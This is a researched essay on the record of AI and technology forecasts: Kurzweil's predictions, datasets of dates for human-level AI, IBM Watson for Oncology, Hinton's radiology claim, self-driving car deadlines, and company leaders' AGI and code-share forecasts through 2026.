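Kurzweil made many short-term predictions, so people could grade him before 2029. By his own count, 127 of 147 were right, or 86%, including 12 that were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University with him, repeated this figure in an article. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the university charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on technologies that improve exponentially, so both men had a business interest in Kurzweil's record.

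Outside graders gave Kurzweil much lower scores. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 predictions for 2009 and asked two groups of volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2020 he did the same with 105 predictions for 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu, in a 2022 essay on the records of well-known futurists, graded Kurzweil from the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited as evidence for the 86% figure.

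| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, for years up to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The volunteers' "right" and "wrong" ratings include "weakly true" and "weakly false". They could not decide on the rest. Luu marked 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 of 62 with some borderline cases added.

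Much of the gap between 7% and 42% comes from the grading rules. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. A grader who treats this as two predictions marks one wrong and one right, while a grader who treats it as one marks it wrong. Luu also required every part of a prediction to be true. Kurzweil had predicted personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books by 2009, and Luu gave him no credit because only the book-sized ones existed.

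Luu objected that Armstrong's percentages were of individual ratings, not predictions. When Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 2019 predictions, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". But a few dissenting volunteers can pull almost any average towards the middle.

None of the percentages accounts for how difficult the predictions were. The few Kurzweil predictions that Luu marked correct included the continued use of cochlear implants and the absence of a worldwide economic collapse, neither of which required a theory of accelerating technology. Luu marked Kurzweil wrong, however, for expecting growing interest in neural networks and genetic algorithms by 2009, partly because interest in neural networks surged only in 2012. Three years is a small error for such an important development, but Kurzweil had named the year. The Wikipedia list also left out Kurzweil's 1990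 prediction that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000, which came true.

Kurzweil's least successful extrapolation concerned life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink as they aged. Luu found that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that the long-term trend was flattening. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date from 2011 to 2029.

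Kurzweil's own score looks indefensible, since even the most generous outside graders gave him only half that score. His reputation survived, and Google made him a director of engineering in 2012, three years after many of his predictions were due to come true.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Judging forecasters in general required collecting more than the famous examples. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

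The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but forecasts of 16 to 25 years were unusually common. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) expected human-level AI in that time. They described a common explanation, which is that forecasters choose such a date because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers.

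They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the suggestion that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Of 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 named a date within five years of their expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a later version of the collection, also found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

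The paper's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, and that both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is weak because a prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012, which excluded, for example, a forty-year forecast made in 1980.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how forecasters had arrived at their dates, not whether they were experts. It had eight columns for this, such as a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label was applied to 62 predictions, the same number as the paper's supposed experts. It covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Brad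 Darrach, the *Life* journalist who had misreported Shakey, therefore counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Moravec, Kurzweil and I. J. Good were counted in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had erred, and Armstrong made a new comparison by occupation. In it, "AGI researchers" are people trying to build general intelligence and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

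| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers resembled futurists, but other AI researchers were half as likely as AGI researchers to choose the popular range. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The correction compares experts' dates only with other people's dates, not with what happened, so it does not show that experts forecast well.

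### Who speaks in public

AI Impacts also cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and by adding some missing predictions. The final collection had 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

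AI Impacts then compared public statements with seven surveys of similar people. Three surveys had medians 7, 11 and 23 years later than the public statements, one had a median two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts put the typical gap at about a decade, which is reasonable for the surveys that differed but high for all seven together. The real gap could be larger, because someone who says in public that AI will certainly exist by 2060 may privately expect it much sooner, but the collection records 2060 as their prediction.

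The selection that probably distorts the record of the 1950s and 1960s could also produce this gap, even if every forecaster was honest. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years and the other 80 expect it later. If 10 of the 20 publish a date, but only 4 of the 80 do, 71% of published forecasts will be early, although only 20% of researchers expect human-level AI that soon. Journalists and editors may strengthen the effect by preferring exciting dates.

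Selection may begin even earlier, when people choose their field. Someone who thinks general intelligence is decades away has less reason to spend a career trying to build it, so optimism may lead people into AGI research as well as result from what they learn there.

Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, found that the collection was narrower than its size suggested. Of the 65 forecasts, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a writer interested in the future of technology, conducted in 2011 and 2012. The study gives 29 for the rest, which would bring the total to 75. The correct number is probably 19, because Muehlhauser puts the three groups' share at "about 70%", and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65.

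The people who searched for forecasts had ties to some of the same communities as the forecasters. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had been active on the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspected that people from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts. While reading for his study, he found several that were missing from the collection.

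### Is "in twenty years" a biased forecast?

A forecaster is biased if their errors tend to go in one direction, and nobody can measure an error before the outcome is known. The forecasts made before 1980 come closest to letting us judge bias. AI Impacts counted six, and all of them gave horizons shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, this would happen by luck only once in 64 times. These forecasters were almost certainly more optimistic than later ones. The forecasts of Simon, Minsky and Good also failed, so the most prominent early scientists were too optimistic.

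Later forecasts could still prove too optimistic or too pessimistic. The typical AI researcher in the collection named 2051, which would be about two decades too pessimistic if human-level AI arrives in 2030 and about three decades too optimistic if it arrives in 2080.

A steady preference for predicting AI in twenty years would be suspicious if the same people kept repeating it, because the date would never get any closer. The collection contains too few people forecasting at widely separated times to test this, and most of its forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. The forecasts may not concern the same event. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, noted that some people meant a nearly perfect copy of a human being and others meant software that could do a job more cheaply than a person. She also found little reasoning behind most of the dates and suspected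 that many were gut reactions.

We also can't tell from the collection why people chose their dates. A researcher might say "twenty years" to attract funding, to avoid being caught out, or because it is an honest guess, and the recorded forecast would be the same in each case. But twenty years is not always long enough to avoid being caught out. Twenty-year forecasts made between 2005 and 2012 fall due between 2025 and 2032, when many of the people who made them will still be working.

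## Watson, radiologists and self-driving cars: dated promises from 2011 to 2023

Most of the forecasts of human-level AI that Armstrong, Grace and Muehlhauser studied are for dates that have not yet arrived. From 2011, companies and researchers also made promises about particular products and jobs, often with dates only a few years away. IBM promised that its Watson computer would transform cancer care, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and many companies gave dates for self-driving cars.

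### IBM's promises for Watson

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings, the best-known champion of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson was a room-size computer that searched reference works for word patterns linking a clue to a likely answer. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, a New York Times article (Lohr, 2021), reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, warned IBM's managers that it might fail a second-grade reading test. Ferrucci, who left IBM in 2012, recalled that this "wasn't the marketing message."

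IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance made the first dated promise in *IBM to Collaborate with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology* (2011). They expected to sell their first joint health products in 18 to 24 months, so by February 2013. IBM did announce commercial health products that month, but it had developed them with other partners, including Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. In March 2012 the hospital had said it aimed to test a treatment adviser with selected doctors late that year and distribute it more widely in late 2013. IBM began selling the adviser, Watson for Oncology, in 2014 or 2015, depending on the account. Software is often a year or two late, and few people would remember this delay if IBM had promised nothing more.

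But Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, called health care the company's "moon shot" and said she was "absolutely positive" about its impact. Like Minsky's 1967 sentence, her forecast was confident but gave no way to test it. Martin Kohn, a senior medical scientist at IBM, recommended starting with a narrower task, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he told Lohr.

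### What MD Anderson bought for $62 million

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed its first contract for a Watson project in June 2012. The system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to read a patient's records, compare them with the medical literature, suggest treatments and find suitable clinical trials. MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer".

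According to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017), the original contract was for $2.4 million, but MD Anderson ended up paying IBM $39 million. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) gives the university auditors' total as $62.1 million. Most of the money that didn't go to IBM went to the consulting firm PwC. No doctor had used the system in ordinary patient care, and no other hospital had tried it. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, an article on a trade website, reports that the auditors quoted an agreement with IBM describing the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

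IBM replied that the auditors had examined only how the hospital bought the system. This was largely true, and the auditors had written that they gave no opinion on its science. IBM also called the project a success, cited 90% accuracy in lung cancer decisions, and said that MD Anderson could probably have put the system to use. Meanwhile, the hospital had changed to new record-keeping software, and nobody had connected IBM's system to it, so the system's patient data were out of date.

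The technology deserved more blame than MIT Technology Review gave it. The magazine concluded that most of the criticism was a reaction to IBM's overoptimistic claims and not to a flaw in the technology. But Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because doctors' notes are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. The 2013 announcement had presented extracting insights from such notes as a proven ability of Watson's, not as a forecast.

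### How Watson for Oncology worked, and what the studies measured

The product that IBM sold to other hospitals depended heavily on people. A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, also published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught Watson which treatments they preferred for which patients. When another hospital entered a case, the program marked treatments green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended. It searched the literature for supporting articles, but its recommendations came from what those doctors had taught it. It did not learn from whether patients had lived or died.

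Like the expert systems of the 1980s, Watson for Oncology needed constant work from specialists. After nearly six years it covered seven types of cancer. When new research changed the standard treatment for advanced lung cancer within a week, Mark Kris, the lead trainer, admitted that the system couldn't "turn around on a dime".

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient to use Watson for Oncology. By 2017 more than 50 had agreements to use it, only two of them in the United States. STAT found no independent study of whether it helped patients. Researchers had mostly measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson agreed with the hospital's own doctors. Concordance was about 33% at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy the system. It reached 96% for some cancers elsewhere.

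Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies from China, South Korea and India. Seven of these, with 1,738 patients, gave a full breakdown:

| Watson's rating of the treatment the doctors chose | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Recommended | 55% |
| For consideration | 29% |
| Not recommended | 10% |
| Not among Watson's options | 6% |

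A salesperson could report 84% agreement from these figures, and a critic could report 55%. Neither number measures how good Watson's advice was, because agreement adds nothing to what the doctors already thought, and in a disagreement either side may be right. Researchers would have had to compare outcomes for patients treated with and without Watson. The strongest case for the product came from a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where general doctors followed its advice almost every time. Their patients would probably have had worse care without it.

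In July 2018 STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes the worst example, in which Watson suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding severely. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the documents attributed the unsafe recommendations to training Watson on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, reports that no patients were harmed.

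### The sale of Watson Health

IBM stopped offering Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022) reports that IBM had spent roughly $4 billion on health companies and that the unit made no profit. IBM's loss was clearly large, though it was not simply the difference between that spending and the sale price, because IBM kept some parts of the business.

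IBM's shareholders bore most of that loss. The company's share price fell by more than 10% between the *Jeopardy!* win and July 2021, while the share prices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google multiplied, though Watson was only one of several reasons. Rometty remained chief executive until 2020. Ronald DePinho, the president of MD Anderson, resigned in March 2017. The trade magazine CIO linked his departure to the Watson project, but the hospital was also in financial trouble after changing its record-keeping software, which it blamed for $405 million in higher costs and lost revenue. DePinho is one of the few leaders in this history who left a post soon after a failed AI project, and the project may not have been the main cause.

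### Hinton's five years, or ten

Hinton, of the University of Toronto, did much of the early research behind deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. According to the magazine Inside Story, he then called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

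The forecast therefore had two dates, 2021 and 2026. Most retellings leave out the second and change the claim. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, which Ars Technica republished in August 2026, describes Hinton as predicting that computers would replace radiologists within five years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes him as declaring that AI would soon kill the profession. Hinton's actual forecast was that AI would do *better* than radiologists. But his advice to stop training them makes little sense unless he also expected AI to take over most of their work, so the retellings represent his meaning fairly, though not his dates.

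Hinton was right early if "do better" means reading a particular kind of image more accurately. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But as a prediction about the whole job, his forecast had failed by 2021 and still looked wrong in 2026. The worst part was his advice to stop training radiologists. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a hospital that stopped taking trainees in 2017 would have had fewer new radiologists from 2022, when it needed more.

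American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 that year. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) found that the workforce could no longer keep up with demand for scans from an ageing population. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

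Radiologists also use a lot of AI. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that contain AI, and roughly three-quarters of them were for radiology. Some mark possible abnormalities, and others draft reports or move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

### Why accuracy on images did not remove the job

A model such as CheXNet does a narrow task on one type of image, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything important, including things the referring doctor didn't ask about. The economist Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, argues that AI does well only where developers have put in the effort and have clean data, and that many conditions lack enough reliably labelled images. People still have to decide which model to use and what to use it for.

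AI and radiologists also make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of a program that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans when radiologists find 90%. Replacing the radiologists would leave no one to find the other 5%. If the two made their errors independently, the radiologists would catch 90% of what the program missed, and together they would find 99.5%. In practice the gain is smaller, because faint nodules are hard for both to find, but it can still be worthwhile.

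False alarms matter just as much. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, ten of them are ill, and the program correctly classifies 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy. It will flag nine or ten ill people and about 50 healthy ones, so roughly five out of six alarms are false. Someone has to check the flagged scans so that patients don't undergo needless tests or surgery.

Checking these programs' answers is hard because most of them don't show how they reached an answer, and people who work with a usually correct machine tend to stop questioning it. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing an incorrect AI prediction. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of doctors said they had received no training in AI. These problems slow adoption, but better programs and training could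 ease them and reduce the number of radiologists needed per thousand scans.

The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* quotes John Mongan, a radiologist and AI specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, who was asked why he still had a job. He said the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Hinton later conceded much of this. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed of change, but right about the direction. He now expected AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

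Hinton was not raising money with his forecast, so no investor could hold him to it. Medical students had the most to lose if it was wrong. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed students in Canada and reported in 2019 that worry about AI had put some of them off radiology. Anyone who chose another specialty for that reason gave up a well-paid career with plenty of openings, and patients had one fewer radiologist to read their scans.

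Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award and, with the physicist John Hopfield, the 2024 Nobel prize in physics. The Nobel committee cited "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", which date mainly from the 1980s.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

In a 2026 interview with Issue Number One, the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compared medical AI with early self-driving cars, which he said needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. He thought health care was "much closer to 2010" than to 2026. His comparison relies on driverless cars having improved greatly by 2026, which they had, though much later than their makers promised.

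Many of those promises blurred the difference between driver assistance and driverless cars. With driver assistance, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driverless car needs nobody at the wheel and must stop safely by itself if it can't continue. The engineering body SAE International calls the usual form of driver assistance level 2. A level 4 car can drive without a person in certain places and conditions, and a level 5 car can do so anywhere a person could.

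| Promise | Due | On the road at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Selected families near Phoenix rode in cars from Google's sister company Waymo, with a safety driver |
| Nissan, 2013: several affordable models that drive themselves | 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: "complete autonomy" in about two years | 2017 | Tesla sold driver assistance |
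| Ford, 2016: a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals, carrying passengers | 2021 | Ford and its partner Argo AI ran cars with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Nearly all rides had human drivers, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
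| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis on a large scale in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise ran test cars with safety drivers |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | Waymo had hundreds of cars |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla had none; Waymo opened a driverless service near Phoenix |
| Musk, 2023: Tesla's system drives better than a person | 2023 | Drivers still had to supervise it constantly |

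Brin came closest, since some ordinary people did ride in the cars by 2017, though with an employee at the wheel. Musk missed most often, partly because he kept naming new dates. In July 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD", after Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its driver assistance, and then made the last forecast in the table. At the end of 2025, eight years after Musk's 2017 deadline, a Tesla owner reported travelling from Los Angeles to South Carolina on the system without taking over, though he sat at the wheel throughout.

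### Why rare events made the last step slow

If a driver-assistance system makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year will have to correct it about once a month and may think it nearly finished. The same car could have a dozen accidents a year with nobody at the wheel. American drivers have a police-reported crash only about once every several hundred thousand miles, so a system that seems almost ready may still need to become hundreds of times more reliable.

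It is also hard to show that a car is safe enough. In the United States, road accidents kill roughly 1.1 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of its driving n miles without a death would be about

e^(−1.1n/100,000,000)

This falls to 5% when n is about 270 million. Developers who want to be 95% sure that their cars are safer than human drivers would therefore need about 270 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, who published this calculation in 2016, estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and simulations, but engineers must think of an unusual situation before they can simulate it.

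A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 created a situation that Waymo had not fully prepared for. Its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. With lights out across much of the city, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

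Human supervision doesn't fully solve the problem, because drivers relax for the same reason radiologists do. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

### The services of 2025 and 2026, and who paid

Waymo dealt with rare events by limiting where its cars drove. It mapped a few cities in detail, fitted its cars with laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and expanded slowly. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is around 57,000 a day, about 6% of the million a day it had once suggested for 2022. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless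 rides a week in October 2025.

Tesla tried to build a system that would work almost anywhere using only cameras. It began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. The next month, Musk said the service would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year, but it did not. In January 2026, Tesla started carrying passengers in a few Austin cars with no employee on board. In the narrowest sense, this was the driverless Tesla that Musk had expected by 2017.

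Carmakers and their shareholders paid for much of the delay. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI closed in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise had carried passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco, but in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down, and California suspended its permits. Many of Cruise's employees lost their jobs. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, resigned in November 2023 and soon started a robotics company.

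From 2016, Tesla's customers could pay several thousand dollars in advance for Full Self-Driving, and by 2022 it cost $15,000. Tesla said in 2016 that all its new cars had the necessary hardware, but in January 2025 Musk acknowledged that many older cars would need new computers. Some owners had sold or scrapped their cars by then, and others sued.

Musk's own losses are harder to find. The million robotaxis he had promised for 2020 did not appear, but Tesla became the world's most valuable carmaker that year. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him about $1 trillion in shares if the company meets a series of targets over the next decade, including a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

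## Company leaders' dates for AGI since 2023, and the money invested

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors put tens and then hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. The heads of the companies they funded soon began naming dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name since the 2000s for human-level AI. They included Elon Musk, who by then ran the AI company xAI as well as Tesla; Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI; and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many of their forecasts covered a year or less, so people can already check them.

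| Forecast | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | False |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | 2025 | Partly true in programming, false elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Months late at Anthropic; unproven for programmers in general |
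| Altman, June 2025: AI systems that can find new insights | 2026 | True |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI that can do any remote work | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all of software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | The later date has not passed |
| Musk, August 2026: AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

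### Musk's moving date

On 8 April 2024 Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, notes that Musk's previous date for AGI was 2029. At the time, Musk was trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI at a valuation of up to $18 billion. HeraldLIVE (2024) also quotes a looser answer from the same interview, in which Musk expected a machine smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years", which allows until April 2026.

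Musk missed both dates. He set no test for "smarter", but one person who is clearly better at intellectual work is enough to refute a claim about "any one human". At the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google's best system scored 35 out of 42, and some students scored higher. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a professional's work on only 2.5% of them. "Probably" implies a probability above 50%, so the forecast's Brier score must be worse than 0.25, like I. J. Good's.

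Musk was still able to raise money after missing the main deadline. xAI raised $6 billion in the month after the interview and another $20 billion in the first week of January 2026, a few days after the deadline had passed. Later that month, Musk said that AI smarter than any person might arrive by the end of 2026 and would arrive no later than 2027.

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, calls this the old forecast with a later date. He says he offered to bet a million dollars against each version and got no reply. The date is later, but the new forecast is also narrower and easier to test. It leaves out physical work, as The Free Press Journal stresses, and requires AI to beat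 people at all work that can be done on a computer, including law, accounting, design and research.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made his best-known forecast in a public interview on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said of a world in which AI writes 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He expected programmers to still decide what a program was for, how to design it and whether it was secure. People who repeat the forecast often leave out the "may" and the work he left to programmers.

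Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Anthropic's own code is the case most favourable to his forecast, since its staff use Claude more than almost anyone. In October 2025, a month after the later deadline, he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude really wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

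Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an article for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. He estimated that AI wrote, on average, about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs. He relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders could not check the figure. But a month earlier Amodei himself had said "70, 80, 90%", a range that starts well below 90%. Greenblatt objected less to the missed date than to Amodei's failure to admit it. He was right to, because the date was a guess about the future, but Amodei could have checked how much of the code Claude was writing before he called his forecast true.

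Later figures come from several companies and studies, which counted different things:

| Code | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% |
| Anthropic, merged code (Greenblatt's estimate) | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic, company-wide | January 2026 | 70% to 90% |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% |
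| Anthropic, merged code | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Study published January 2026 | About 29% |
| 5,682 widely used open-source projects | July 2026 | At least 5% |

*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) gives the January figures and the Microsoft figure. Anthropic's first and last figures are from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's article on the same Anthropic report gives "over 90" in its headline and "more than 80 percent" in its text.

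The higher number may be closer to the truth. Anthropic said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the new total, people would be writing

8 × 0.2 = 1.6

times as much code as before. That is hard to believe of a company where some engineers have stopped writing code altogether. People write less than they did in 2024 only if Claude's share is above 87.5%. Either Claude's share was near 90% by the spring of 2026, or Anthropic counted different code for the two figures. On the first reading, Amodei's forecast came true at his own company more than half a year late, which fits Greenblatt's estimate that it would take nine to fifteen months instead of three to six.

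The share of code that AI writes across the whole industry remains unmeasured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Nesbitt (2026) counted only the open-source changes that programmers had declared as involving AI, and found that their share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% the following July. Many programmers don't declare it, so the true figure is higher. The technology blogger at Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, hoping to laugh at it. When the year was up, his post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of that day's lines of code.

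The share of lines written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. If a programmer still writes 1,000 lines a week and AI adds another 9,000, AI has written 90% of the code without saving the programmer any effort. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, it would make the company's engineers less than twice as productive.

In January 2026 Amodei went further and said the industry might be only six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This forecast included the design decisions he had left to people the year before.

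### Altman's agents

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as booking a trip or fixing a program, with little supervision. Altman hedged with "may" and "first", so strictly speaking nothing that happened in 2025 could have proved him wrong. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, promised without hedging that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world during 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

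Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, argues in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this happened outside programming. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. He accepts that coding agents had become very good. Programmers are part of the workforce, so Altman's first clause is arguably true.

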